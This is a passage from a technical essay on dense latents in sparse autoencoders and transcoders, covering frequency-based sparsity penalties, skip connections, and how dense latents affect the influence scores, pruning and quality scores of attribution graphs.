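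The averages that Zhuo and colleagues report limit how many latents can be dense, meaning that they fire on more than 10% of tokens. With 360 active latents per token, their Cross-Layer TopK model can have fewer than 3,600 dense latents. At layer 36 it activates only 0.90 latents per token on average, so at most eight of that layer's latents can be dense and none can fire on every token. If that layer's output has a constant part, latents from earlier layers must supply at least some of it.

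Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found latents whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match a single MLP neuron. These neuron-like latents fire more than ten times as often as the others on average, and they make up over half of all activations in late layers. They are also far more likely to reappear when the transcoder is trained from another seed. So the frequent latents in transcoders tend to be the ones that correspond to neurons in the original layer.

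But latents can fire frequently without being dense. In a million-latent transcoder with 64 active latents per token, about 11,500 neuron-like latents account for 12.8% of activations, so each fires on about 0.07% of tokens on average. This is less than a hundredth of the usual cut-off for dense latents. Latents that fire on 30% of tokens may be quite different from these neuron-like ones.

Interpretability scores also do not settle whether dense latents carry real signals. Smith and colleagues found that SAE latents get harder to explain as they fire more often. They had a language model explain each latent from example texts. This would work badly for a signal about confidence, even if the signal were real. They are unsure whether dense latents should be removed.

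### Testing a particular latent

The quickest way to tell whether a dense latent is acting as a bias is to check how much its activation varies. If the activation averages 5 with a standard deviation of 0.2, more than 99.8% of the latent's squared output is constant, and the latent is mostly acting as a bias. Its decoder vector should then point along the average MLP output. One can confirm this by fixing the activation at its average and checking that the reconstruction doesn't get noticeably worse.

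Retraining with centred inputs and an output bias, at the same L0, also tests whether a dense latent only handles an offset. If it does, it should disappear without the FVU rising. If it comes back, a second run with a different seed can show whether it reflects a stable part of the activations. The comparison should measure how much of the latent's decoder vector lies in the span of the other run's dense decoder vectors, because looking for an identical latent could miss a subspace that both runs share.

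A latent can pass these tests and still have no role in the model's behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a small set of active neurons, after a learned linear correction, preserved Gemma 3 4B's predictions better than transcoders did, despite a much larger reconstruction error. Some of what transcoders learn therefore improves reconstruction but has little effect on the model's predictions. The more decisive test is to hold the original MLP's output along the latent's decoder vector at its average value, measure how much the model's predictions change, and repeat this for random directions with the same variance. If the predictions change much more for the dense latent's direction than for the random ones, they depend on that direction.

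Removing a dense latent with a stronger penalty on frequent firing is less informative, because several rarer latents may take over the same tokens and write in nearly the same direction. The signal would then still be present, but split among them. Comparing the new latents' decoder vectors and active tokens with those of the old one would show whether this had happened.

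## Penalties and architectures that reduce dense latents

The ordinary sparsity penalty depends only on the total amount of firing, so the most direct remedy for dense latents is to penalise each activation more heavily the more often its latent fires. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced JumpReLU SAEs in 2024, they expected that changing the loss could achieve this, but they didn't test such a change. In 2025, Smith and colleagues developed a penalty of this kind and used it to remove most dense latents from an SAE. Another approach is to add a skip connection to a transcoder, so that its latents don't have to reproduce the linear part of the MLP's behaviour. Skip connections clearly reduce a transcoder's error, but they haven't been shown to reduce density.

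### A price that rises with frequency

The penalty from Smith and colleagues adds a squared term to the usual L0 penalty:

$$S_{\text{freq}} = \lambda\sum_i f_i\left(1+\frac{f_i}{f_0}\right).$$

Here $f_i$ is the latent's firing frequency in the current batch, and $f_0$ is the frequency at which the squared term equals the ordinary one. The table compares one dense latent with fifty rare ones whose firing frequencies add up to the same value.

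| | L0 penalty | $f_0 = 0.1$ | $f_0 = 0.01$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One latent firing on 50% of tokens | $0.5\lambda$ | $3.0\lambda$ | $25.5\lambda$ |
| Fifty latents firing on 1% each | $0.5\lambda$ | $0.55\lambda$ | $1.0\lambda$ |

Training responds to the penalty's derivative with respect to a latent's firing frequency $f_i$, which is $\lambda(1+2f_i/f_0)$. With $f_0 = 0.1$, this is $11\lambda$ for a latent that fires 50% of the time and $1.2\lambda$ for one that fires 1% of the time.

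A simpler penalty, $\lambda\sum_i f_i^2$, would need no $f_0$. But it barely penalizes rare firing. At a frequency of one in 10,000, the marginal penalty, $2\lambda f_i$, is only $0.0002\lambda$. Smith and colleagues note that this pulls frequencies toward their average, leaving few rare latents as well as few dense ones. Their version keeps the full L0 penalty for rare latents, so the lower end of the frequency distribution changes little.

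### From on-off decisions to a gradient

Like L0, a latent's firing frequency in a batch changes in jumps and has no useful gradient. Over the whole dataset, though, it falls smoothly as the threshold $\theta_i$ rises. It falls at a rate equal to the density of pre-activations at the threshold, because raising the threshold slightly zeroes the activations just above it.

The straight-through estimator that Rajamanoharan and colleagues use for JumpReLU estimates this density by counting near misses. In a batch of $B$ tokens, with bandwidth $\varepsilon$,

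$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial \theta_i} \approx -\frac{1}{B\,\varepsilon}\,\#\left\{t : |a_{i,t}-\theta_i| < \frac{\varepsilon}{2}\right\},$$

where $\#$ means the number of tokens that meet the condition. They use $B = 4{,}096$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$. If 8 tokens have pre-activations within 0.0005 of the threshold, the estimate is about −1.95, so raising the threshold by 0.0001 should lower the frequency by about 0.02 percentage points. The L0 penalty then has a gradient of $-1.95\lambda$ for the threshold. For a latent that fires on half of all tokens, the frequency penalty with $f_0 = 0.1$ multiplies this by 11. Gradient descent raises the threshold, which removes the latent's weakest activations first.

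In Google DeepMind's SAEs, this estimator trains only the thresholds. One of the developers explains under *jumprelu saes early access to gemma 2 saes* that using it to train the other parameters too worked less well. Anthropic's recipe on the Transformer Circuits Thread instead lets the gradient reach all parameters, so adding a frequency penalty could also change the encoder vector's direction or lower the bias.

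The estimator gives a gradient only for tokens whose pre-activation is near the threshold. Suppose a latent has an average pre-activation of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a threshold of 0.001. No token comes close to the threshold, so the penalty has no gradient for this latent however large $\lambda$ is. Latents that start out always on because of a constant offset in the inputs could be in this position, and the penalty would then work on them only if the inputs were centred. This follows from how the estimator is defined, but nobody appears to have tested it on a transcoder.

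The code also has to measure frequency over a large batch because, on average, the square of a frequency estimated from $B$ tokens exceeds the true square by $f(1-f)/B$. With 4,096 tokens and $f_0 = 0.01$, this excess raises a rare latent's penalty by about 2%. If the code computed a separate frequency for every 32 tokens, the penalty on rare latents would roughly quadruple, which could cause them to die.

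### What the penalty did in SAEs

Smith and colleagues trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, with $f_0$ at 0.1 and at 0.01. The penalty suppressed latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens and left the rest of the frequency distribution almost unchanged, particularly at $f_0 = 0.1$. At the same L0, reconstruction was slightly worse than with the ordinary penalty, but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had thought reconstruction might worsen more. They suspected that Gated SAEs, which have few latents that fire this often, might already be close to the lowest error possible without such latents.

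The L1 penalty, another possible way to prevent dense latents, seems to have a larger drawback. In the JumpReLU experiments, replacing the L0 penalty with L1 worsened the trade-off between sparsity and error.

The penalty's measured effect on interpretability depends on how the latents' scores are averaged. The usual average counts every latent equally, so a few uninterpretable latents that are active all the time barely change it. Smith and colleagues therefore also weighted each latent's score by how often it is active. The unweighted scores showed no clear pattern. With weighting, the penalised SAEs tended to score better than ordinary JumpReLU SAEs, and Gated SAEs scored best at low L0.

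The penalty is designed to move activations from dense latents to rare ones. Rare latents tend to score higher, so this shift can raise the weighted average score even if the dictionary describes the model no better.

### The losses behind Gemma Scope 2

McDougall and colleagues use two penalties in Gemma Scope 2. The main one keeps the number of active latents $L_0$ near a target $L_0^{*}$:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^{*}}\left(L_0-L_0^{*}\right)^2 .$$

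The factor $2/L_0^{*}$ was meant to make the gradient roughly match that of the ordinary L0 penalty when $L_0$ is twice the target. At that point, however, the gradient is $4\lambda$, compared with $\lambda$ for the ordinary penalty. The two are equal when $L_0$ is only 25% above the target. Above that level, a coefficient carried over from an ordinary JumpReLU run should push $L_0$ down more strongly than it did in that run.

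This penalty does nothing to discourage dense latents and may slightly favour them. As written, it applies to each token separately, so its average includes the variance of $L_0$ between tokens. A latent that fires on every token adds nothing to that variance, while fifty independent latents that each fire on 2% of tokens add about 0.98. With a target of 50, using the one always-on latent instead of those fifty lowers the penalty by about $0.04\lambda$ per token. Extra firing also lowers the penalty on any token where fewer than $L_0^{*}$ latents are active.

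The Matryoshka loss used in the same release also tends to produce latents that fire often, because it favours innermost-group latents that are useful on many tokens. In the residual-stream SAEs for Gemma 3 1B, the early latents fired much more often than the later ones.

A second penalty therefore targets frequent latents directly. McDougall and colleagues describe it as a modification of the penalty from Smith and colleagues but publish no formula, cut-off or coefficient. One form that would fit the description is

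$$\lambda_F\sum_i \max(0,\ f_i-f_c),$$

which charges a latent only for the part of its frequency above a cut-off $f_c$. With $f_c = 0.1$, a latent at 50% costs $0.4\lambda_F$ and one at 9% costs nothing.

An aggressive setting of McDougall and colleagues' penalty removed every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. They measured this over about 51 million tokens, using SAEs on the residual stream of several Gemma 3 models. They do not compare the SAEs' error with and without the penalty, so how removing those latents affects it is unknown.

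It is also unclear whether the Gemma Scope 2 CLTs received the frequency penalty. The main text describes one training method for the whole release, but an appendix on efficient computation says that multi-layer models typically train with BatchTopK and switch to JumpReLU afterwards. BatchTopK has no learned thresholds for the penalty to raise. It makes sense to count the dense latents in a Gemma Scope 2 transcoder or CLT before assuming it has none.

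Rajamanoharan and colleagues found it hard to see how to reduce dense latents in dictionaries trained with TopK. Groups that train TopK transcoders therefore have more reason to consider changing the architecture.

### A linear path around the latents

A skip transcoder adds a learned linear map from the MLP's input to its output:

$$\hat y = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}} .$$

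The skip matrix can replace all the pairs of opposite latents that might otherwise copy the MLP's linear behaviour. In Pythia-160M, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, the matrix has as many parameters as 384 latents, about 1% of a dictionary of 32,768.

The skip connection can also supply some of the constant part of the output, because it contributes $W_{\text{skip}}\,\mu$ on average, where $\mu$ is the average input. In a CLT with no decoder bias, this could replace an always-on latent, although a plain bias would do the same with far fewer parameters and would not vary with the input.

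Paulo and colleagues tested skip transcoders in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. For Pythia-160M, they report both plain and skip transcoders, which isolates the effect of the skip connection. The table gives the FVU of both.

| Layer | Plain transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 19.3% | 14.7% |
| 4 | 25.7% | 12.6% |
| 6 | 22.2% | 13.5% |
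| 8 | 14.8% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 15.6% | 11.2% |

Adding the skip connection lowered the average FVU from 16.4% to 10.3%. With 32 active latents, replacing the MLP raised the language model's loss by 1.23% with a plain transcoder and 0.73% with a skip transcoder. Automated interpretability scores were about the same or slightly higher with the skip. The improvement comes partly from a dense matrix that L0 does not count, so a plain and a skip transcoder with the same L0 are not equally sparse in every sense. The results for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B compare skip transcoders only with SAEs, so they do not isolate the effect of the skip.

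McDougall and colleagues also found that skip connections improved the trade-off between FVU and L0 in both per-layer transcoders and CLTs. In a CLT, each skip maps a layer's MLP input only to that layer's output. They then built attribution graphs for one prompt in Gemma 3 1B and found that, in both designs, adding skips reduced the number of latents needed to reach a given share of the total influence. This count is related to the replacement score but is a different measure, and a single prompt is little evidence.

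The only direct comparison found no evidence that skip connections reduce the number of dense latents, even though they remove one reason for having them. Paulo and colleagues plotted the firing frequencies of plain and skip transcoders and found them similar. Both kinds had fewer dense latents and more rare ones than SAEs trained on the MLP's output, so the skip connection was not responsible for the reduction.

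One possible reason is that the plain transcoders approximated the linear part with many ordinary latents instead of a few dense ones. Another is that the remaining dense latents carry something that is not linear in the input. TopK also keeps $K$ latents active on every token, with or without a skip, so L0 could not fall. Comparing JumpReLU transcoders with and without a skip at equal FVU would be more informative, because the skip could then lower L0.

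Skip connections move linear work out of the nodes of an attribution graph and into its edges. Leaving aside attention and normalisation, the direct contribution of latent $i$ in layer 3 to the pre-activation of latent $j$ in layer 5 becomes

$$z_i\; w_j\cdot\left(I+W_{\text{skip}}^{4}\right)d_i ,$$

where $W_{\text{skip}}^{4}$ is the skip matrix of layer 4 and $I$ is the identity. The edge is still linear, as Paulo and colleagues expected when they wrote that skips should not obstruct circuit discovery. But an edge can now be strong because of what an MLP in between did, and the graph has no node that shows it.

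### Where a suppressed signal goes

If a dense latent carries a real signal, as the retraining experiments on SAEs suggest many do, a frequency penalty moves that signal elsewhere, such as into the error or into several rarer latents.

The simple model from the previous section, in which a latent fires whenever the reduction in squared error $p^2$ exceeds the price, gives a sense of the first outcome. With the frequency penalty, the condition becomes

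$$p^2 > \lambda\left(1+\frac{2f}{f_0}\right).$$

The table applies it to a signal that varies around zero, which a pair of opposite latents reconstructs together, and to a signal that is almost always positive. Averages and spreads are in units of $\sqrt\lambda$, and the last column gives the fraction of the signal's squared size that no latent reconstructs.

| Signal | Penalty | Each latent fires on | Left in the error |
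|---|---|---:|---:|
| Average 0, spread 3 | L0 | 37% | 1% |
| | $f_0 = 0.1$ | 22% | 10% |
| | $f_0 = 0.01$ | 8% | 41% |
| Average 3, spread 1 | L0 | 98% | 0.1% |
| | $f_0 = 0.1$ | 44% | 31% |
| | $f_0 = 0.01$ | 9% | 79% |

In this model, bringing a strong signal below the 10% cut-off loses much of it, unless a bias or skip connection can represent it instead. The SAEs that Smith and colleagues trained lost their dense latents with a much smaller drop in reconstruction quality. Perhaps the signals were weak. But the model does not include other latents that could represent the signal, and splitting a dense latent is an easy way to reduce the penalty. With $f_0 = 0.1$, a latent that fires on 50% of tokens incurs a penalty of $3.0\lambda$. Five latents that each cover a fifth of those tokens incur $1.0\lambda$ in total and can reconstruct the signal equally well.

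Smith and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. In the discussion under *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a reader objected that frequent latents may be axes of a dense subspace, in which case splitting them would improve interpretability scores but move the dictionary further from the model's own features. One of the developers replied that this was quite plausible. Another argued that an ad hoc penalty is acceptable as long as the evaluation measures what one cares about. The reader answered that automated interpretability scores do not.

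The scores could mislead when a dense latent is split into several latents. JumpReLU latents that read the same direction with different thresholds would fire on overlapping tokens, so the pieces must also read something else, such as the topic. One piece might carry the position signal in computer code and another the same signal in dialogue. Each would look specific and be easy to label, but the signal they share would no longer appear as a single latent.

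To tell the two outcomes apart, one can train the same transcoder with and without the penalty, then measure how much the penalised version writes on each token along the decoder direction of a dense latent from the unpenalised version. If these amounts closely follow the dense latent's activations, other latents have taken over the signal. If they do not, and the error along that direction has grown, the signal has moved into the error. No published study appears to report this comparison for a transcoder or CLT, or to report how much a frequency penalty raises FVU in either.

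The alternative is to keep the dense latents and label them. Even a wide SAE has few enough of them to examine by hand. Comparing their activations with quantities like position in the context or the entropy of the model's prediction should be more informative than reading example texts. Two latents that point in opposite directions can share one label, with a sign to distinguish them. Readers who find dense latents distracting can filter them out of a finished graph and restore them later, which isn't possible if a penalty removed them during training.

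## What dense latents do to attribution graphs

An attribution graph ranks latents by how much they contribute to one prediction, whether or not they are interpretable. Dense latents tend to rank high because they are active on nearly every token, each can contribute a little to many other latents, and the ranking adds up the magnitudes of contributions, even those that cancel.

### From a prompt to a graph

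Ameisen and colleagues build the graph from a single run of the model:

1. Record the attention patterns (how strongly each token draws on earlier ones) and the divisors in the normalisation layers, and hold both fixed.
2. Replace each MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction plus its error on that token, so that the output still matches the original model exactly.
3. Create a node for each input token, each active latent at each position, each error and each likely next token.
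4. Compute the direct effect of every node on every later one.

The open-source library *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) includes up to ten candidate next tokens in an attribution graph, or fewer if those cover 95% of the probability.

Freezing attention and normalisation makes everything between one latent's decoder and another's encoder linear. For a source latent $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ and a target latent $t$ in layer $\ell_t$, the edge is

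$$A_{s\to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t} (d_s^{\ell})^{\top} J^{\ell}_{s\to t}\, w_t .$$

Here $z_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\ell}$ its decoder vector for layer $\ell$, and $w_t$ the target's encoder vector. The matrix $J$ adds up every frozen route from source to target, along the residual stream and through attention heads that copy information to later tokens. For a per-layer transcoder, the sum has only one term. One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges, and in a CLT without biases these edges add up to the target's pre-activation.

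The raw graph can have millions of edges, so the next step is to score the nodes. It divides the absolute value of each edge by the total absolute input of its target,

$$\hat A_{t,s} = \frac{|A_{s\to t}|}{\sum_u |A_{u\to t}|},$$

and then adds up the products of these shares along all paths:

$$B = \hat A+\hat A^2+\hat A^3+\dots = (I-\hat A)^{-1}-I .$$

One can read $B$ as describing a random walk that starts at the predicted token and steps backwards, choosing each source with a probability equal to its share of the current node's input. The walk stops when it reaches an input token or an error node, since neither has incoming edges. A node's influence is the probability that the walk passes through it.

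Pruning keeps the most influential nodes that together account for about 80% of the total influence, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. Ameisen and colleagues report that this typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500. For one prompt about an acronym, the 80% threshold left 55 nodes and a 95% threshold left 236.

### A dense latent in the graph

A latent that fires on 90% of tokens becomes about 27 nodes in a 30-token prompt. Each node needs its own backward pass and can have edges to latents at its own position and every later one.

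Twenty such latents would add 540 nodes. With 360 active latents per token, the graph has 10,800 latent nodes, so the dense ones make up only 5%. But if pruning cut the total to a tenth and kept all 540, they would make up half of the remaining latent nodes. These figures are invented, and the share of dense nodes that survives pruning depends on each node's influence.

Weak edges can give a node high influence if there are enough of them. Suppose the walk has a 1% chance of passing through each of 100 latents, and one node of a dense latent supplies 2% of each one's input. Its influence through them is $100\times 0.01\times 0.02 = 0.02$. A sparse latent that supplies half the input to one of the 100 has an influence of only 0.005, even though it is a far better explanation of why that latent fired.

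Dense latents may also displace others before pruning begins. The *circuit-tracer* page on PyPI gives a default limit of 7,500 latent nodes, which the 30-token prompt above would exceed. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues describe a search that expands the most influential nodes first. A search like that would include nodes with inflated influence in place of more specific latents.

The reader then has to work out what each surviving node represents. Graph viewers show the texts on which a latent fires most strongly, which works well for a latent that fires only on something specific, such as Polish surnames. For a latent that fires on 90% of tokens, those texts are a tiny and possibly unrepresentative sample. They may have no common topic, or share one that has little to do with why the latent fires on an ordinary token. Ameisen and colleagues also show examples at lower activations,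 which should help.

Automatic labelling has the same difficulty. In June 2025, Neuronpedia, a website that hosts an interactive graph viewer, introduced a method that gives a language model the latent's top activating tokens, the tokens that follow them and the output tokens the latent most promotes (Lin, 2025, *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*). The new method labelled one latent "cities" that the old method had described as a mix of locations, political words and code. Lin expects the new method may do worse on subtle patterns that run over longer texts, though no such cases had turned up. A latent that tracks position in the context responds to that sort of pattern.

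### Contributions that cancel

Consider a target latent with four inputs, two from sparse latents and two from dense ones.

| Source | Edge | Share of absolute input |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sparse latent A | +1 | 12.5% |
| Sparse latent B | +1 | 12.5% |
| Dense latent C | +3 | 37.5% |
| Dense latent D | −3 | 37.5% |
| Sum | +2 | 100% |

The contributions of the two dense latents cancel, so the net input of 2 comes from the sparse latents. The dense pair still gets 75% of the normalised influence because the method takes absolute values before summing.

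Pruning can make this worse. Ameisen and colleagues' pseudocode ranks nodes from most to least influential and keeps a node only if the running total of influence, including that node, is at or below the threshold. If these four were the only nodes, C and D would bring the total to 75%, and adding either sparse latent would bring it to 87.5%. A threshold of 80% would therefore keep C and D, which cancel, and remove both sparse latents, which account for the net input. A rule that adds nodes until the total reaches 80% would keep at least one sparse latent. Real graphs rank thousands of nodes together, so the effect is rarely this extreme.

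Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative to taking absolute values. Here that would give C 60% of the influence and A and B 20% each. D would disappear, so the graph would no longer show that something offsets C.

Testing one latent at a time does not expose the problem. Removing C alone lowers the target's input from 2 to −1 and turns the target off, while removing D alone raises the input to 5. Both latents look important, and in a sense they are, but removing them together leaves the input at 2, so they make no net difference.

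In the main validation of influence scores, Ameisen and colleagues removed every latent in the graphs of 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effect on later latents with the influence predicted from the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72, which is good evidence that influence tracks the effects of single latents. But a graph full of cancelling pairs could also pass this test, because the two latents in a pair were never removed together.

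The opposite pairs of dense latents that are common in SAEs are unlikely to cancel like this at a single position, since the two latents in most pairs never fire on the same token. Cancellation is more plausible when a target receives several nearly constant signals. If one dense latent adds about 3 on every token, the target can stay sparse only if something else subtracts about 3. In a CLT without encoder biases, that has to come from other inputs. In a transcoder with encoder biases, the bias can do it, but the graph has no node for the bias. The graph would then show the dense latent's +3 as 60% of the visible input, without showing that a bias cancels it. This is inferred from the equations, and how common it is in trained transcoders has not been measured.

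Influential latents in real graphs can work against the correct answer. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* traces how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be larger than 11. The latent ranked 14th of 137 by influence promotes small numbers and suppresses large ones. Goodfire does not report how often this latent fires in general, so it may not be dense.

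### What the usual scores reward

The two standard scores for a graph's quality measure how much of the influence avoids error nodes. The **replacement score** $R$ is the probability that the random walk ends at an input token instead of an error node. The **completeness score** $C$ is the share of all the walk's steps that land on something other than an error node, so the earlier steps of a path that ends in error still count toward it.

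Zhuo and colleagues give exact definitions, and from these one can derive a simple relation. Each walk takes some number of steps, $T$ on average, and at most one of them lands on an error node. Therefore

$$C = 1-\frac{1-R}{T} .$$

Longer paths raise completeness even when the replacement score stays the same. This helps explain why two graphs that Ameisen and colleagues show for one prompt have nearly equal completeness scores but different replacement scores. The CLT graph scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while the per-layer graph scores 0.78 and 0.37. By this formula, the average path has about 2.0 steps in the CLT graph and 2.9 in the per-layer graph.

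Neither score depends on whether anyone can interpret the latents on a path, so a path through an unlabeled dense latent counts as much as one through a latent labeled "Texas".

Dense latents can even raise both scores while contributing nothing. Suppose the four edges in the example lead directly to the predicted token, and that the sparse latents get 70% of their input from input tokens and 30% from error nodes. Without the dense pair, the replacement score is 0.70. Now let the dense latents sit in an early layer, where there are few earlier errors to pick up, and get 90% of their input from input tokens. With them included,

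$$R = 0.25\times 0.70+0.75\times 0.90 = 0.85 .$$

Completeness also rises, from 0.85 to 0.925, although the net input to the prediction has not changed and three quarters of the influence now passes through latents that nobody can label.

A larger L0 can raise the replacement score even when reconstruction is worse. Zhuo and colleagues scored four CLTs for Qwen3-8B-Base on the same 100 prompts. L0 in the table is summed over all 36 layers.

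| CLT | L0 | FVU | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Per-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-Layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The JumpReLU CLT has the worst reconstruction but the second-highest replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to its larger L0, which gives the graph more latents for influence to pass through. Cross-Layer TopK scores highest with 20% fewer active latents than the JumpReLU CLT, so better reconstruction also matters.

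The explanation is plausible, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of L0. L0 cannot explain why Cross-Layer BatchTopK matches Per-Layer TopK's score with 71 fewer active latents and a higher FVU. Per-Layer TopK is also the only one of the four that must activate the same number of latents in every layer, which could account for its low score. The three lowest scores differ by at most 0.012.

Lindsey and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison in their GPT-2 replication by varying the sparsity of each architecture. They treat the result as a trade-off in which a higher replacement score comes with a higher L0. Replacement scores are therefore hard to compare unless L0 is similar.

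None of this shows that the extra activations in the JumpReLU CLT come from dense latents. But 41.2% of its latents are dead, so its larger L0 is spread over only the remaining live ones. The average live latent fires on about 0.065% of tokens, roughly twice as often as in Cross-Layer TopK. Both averages are far below the 10% cut-off, but either model could still have some dense latents.

Lindsey and colleagues also advise training with an L0 about 5–10 times higher than the finished graph should have, then pruning the rest. This gave the best balance of sparsity and replacement score in their tests. But because pruning ranks latents by influence, dense latents may be among the last removed.

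Adding skip connections to per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 lowered their reconstruction error but did not improve replacement scores. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the skip connections carry errors from earlier layers forward into later computation. In Llama 3.2 1B, skip connections still gave an overall advantage. Skip connections might in theory take over linear computation from dense latents, but they do not reliably reduce the influence of error nodes in the graph.

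### Dead latents and error nodes

Dead latents never appear in an attribution graph, because only active latents become nodes. They harm the graph by reducing the dictionary's capacity, which leaves more of each MLP output in the error nodes.

The scaling results in Zhuo and colleagues' paper allow a rough estimate of the loss. In their TopK CLTs, FVU falls in proportion to $m^{-0.16}$, where $m$ is the number of latents per layer. If dead latents simply make the dictionary smaller, losing 41.2% of them multiplies FVU by

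$$0.588^{-0.16} \approx 1.09 .$$

That would raise Cross-Layer TopK from 27.07% to about 29.5%, closing just under half of the gap to the JumpReLU CLT. The rest of the gap must have other causes. This estimate assumes that the same scaling law holds for JumpReLU.

Small errors accumulate along a path. If 10% of the input at every step comes from error nodes, a two-step path avoids them 81% of the time and a seven-step path 48%. At 15%, the figures are 72% and 32%. Per-layer transcoders have longer paths than CLTs, so the same amount of error affects their graphs more. In the per-layer graph for a prompt about Copenhagen, Ameisen and colleagues found a path through seven successive Copenhagen latents, all of which the CLT replaced with latents in layer 1.

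They also point out that one missing latent in such a chain can stop the trace. A CLT has fewer latents in the chain, but each accounts for more of the computation. If training never produced a live latent for Copenhagen in layer 1, either later latents would have to replace it or its contribution would end up in the error nodes of several layers.

A graph can become useless when error nodes dominate. Ameisen and colleagues describe a malware request written in scrambled spelling. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led the model to refuse. The unusual text probably caused this, not dead latents, but a dictionary with too few live latents could leave the same kind of gap on ordinary text.

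*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports an extreme case in transcoders trained with 4,096 latents for each layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat. In layer 0, a sparsity coefficient of $10^{-6}$ left 99.29% of latents dead. Every latent node in that layer of an attribution graph would therefore be one of the same 29 or so latents, whatever the prompt.

Setting the sparsity penalty's coefficient to zero for the affected layers revived dead latents without harming reconstruction. Without that penalty, however, the revived latents could become dense unless the activation function itself limits how many latents fire.

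### Hiding dense latents

The simplest remedy after training is to hide any latent that fires more often than some cut-off. Neuronpedia's viewer appears to offer this. The links to example graphs in the paper by Hanna and colleagues set `densityThreshold` to 1. If this setting is the highest firing frequency that the viewer will display, a value of 1 hides nothing. The command-line options listed on PyPI include thresholds for nodes and edges but not for density, so anyone using them would have to filter the graph with separately measured firing frequencies.

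Hiding dense latents is harmless when their contributions cancel. In the four-edge example, the visible edges would be +1 and +1, which add up to the true net input of 2 because the dense edges cancel. If the dense edges were +3 and −2, the net input would be 3, but the visible edges would still add up to 2. Adding up the hidden edges for each important target is therefore a useful check. The filtered graph still accounts for the target's activity if this sum is close to zero, but a large sum means that a hidden latent is part of the explanation.

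The filter also removes indirect paths that run through dense latents. If a token affects a dense latent that in turn affects the prediction, the filter removes both edges, and the token may look irrelevant. This matters because many dense latents seem to carry real signals, at least in SAEs.

A cut-off based on firing frequency can also hide one signal and leave its counterpart visible. Hanna and colleagues traced how Gemma 2 2B completes a Spanish sentence about Michael Jordan, and found a group of latents for Spanish or non-English text. When they set these latents to −2 times their original activations, the model continued in English. On a mostly English corpus, a latent for Spanish fires rarely even if it fires on every Spanish token, while a latent for English would be dense. The cut-off could leave the language signal visible in the graph for the Spanish prompt but hide it in the graph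 for the English translation.

Lindsey and colleagues score pruned graphs more transparently. When they remove a latent's node, they add its contribution to the error node at the same layer and position before taking absolute values. Applying this method to dense latents would show how much of a graph's replacement score depends on them, but the result depends on where the latents are. If C and D share a layer and a position, their contributions cancel inside one error node; otherwise, each increases the influence of a different error node, and 75% of the influence comes from error.

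### Grouping latents and comparing prompts

Grouping reduces the number of nodes without hiding anything. Ameisen and colleagues combine latents with similar roles into "supernodes" and prefer groups whose members affect later nodes in the same direction. The 27 nodes of one dense latent are an obvious candidate if they have similar effects, but the preference for a shared direction rules out grouping C and D. Grouping after pruning also comes too late to change the ranking. C and D would cancel only if the code added their edges before taking absolute values.

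Ameisen and colleagues mostly group latents by hand, because none of the automatic methods they tried covered every case. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* proposes an automatic method that measures how each latent responds to a set of related prompts and groups latents by those responses. A dense latent would stand out if its activation barely varied across the prompts, even if the examples that activate it most make no sense.

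Comparing prompts is the most promising way to separate constant contributions from those specific to a prompt. Goodfire built its graph from one prompt, then ran about 100 versions of the prompt with different starting years. This showed something the original graph could not have: the latent with the strongest effect on the answer "18" favoured large numbers, especially those above 60, largely regardless of the starting year. Goodfire suggests that combining scores from several prompts might remove such distracting latents.

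The comparison should use the size of each contribution, not just whether a latent is active. If a second, similar prompt gives the target edges of 0, 0, +3.1 and −2.9, subtracting them from the original edges leaves +1, +1, −0.1 and −0.1. The sparse latents then account for 91% of the absolute difference, and the dense ones stay in the graph with the other 9%. The table compares this with the other treatments of the same four edges.

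| Treatment | Sparse pair | Dense pair | Error nodes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Absolute values | 25% | 75% | 0% |
| Negative edges set to zero | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Dense pair moved to one error node | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Dense pair moved to two error nodes | 25% | 0% | 75% |
| Difference between two prompts | 91% | 9% | 0% |

Subtraction works well only when the prompts are closely matched. Attention patterns and normalisation differ between prompts, so the weight between two latents can change even if the source's activation doesn't. The tokens also have to line up, or a latent that tracks position will seem to vary just because the tokens have shifted.

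Comparing related prompts hides what they have in common. Ameisen and colleagues suggest leaving out latents that are active in every prompt of a family, and note that their simplified diagrams already omit "boring" but necessary parts, such as latents that recognise a maths problem. Explaining why the model answered 95 and not 94 doesn't require those latents, but explaining why it did arithmetic at all does.

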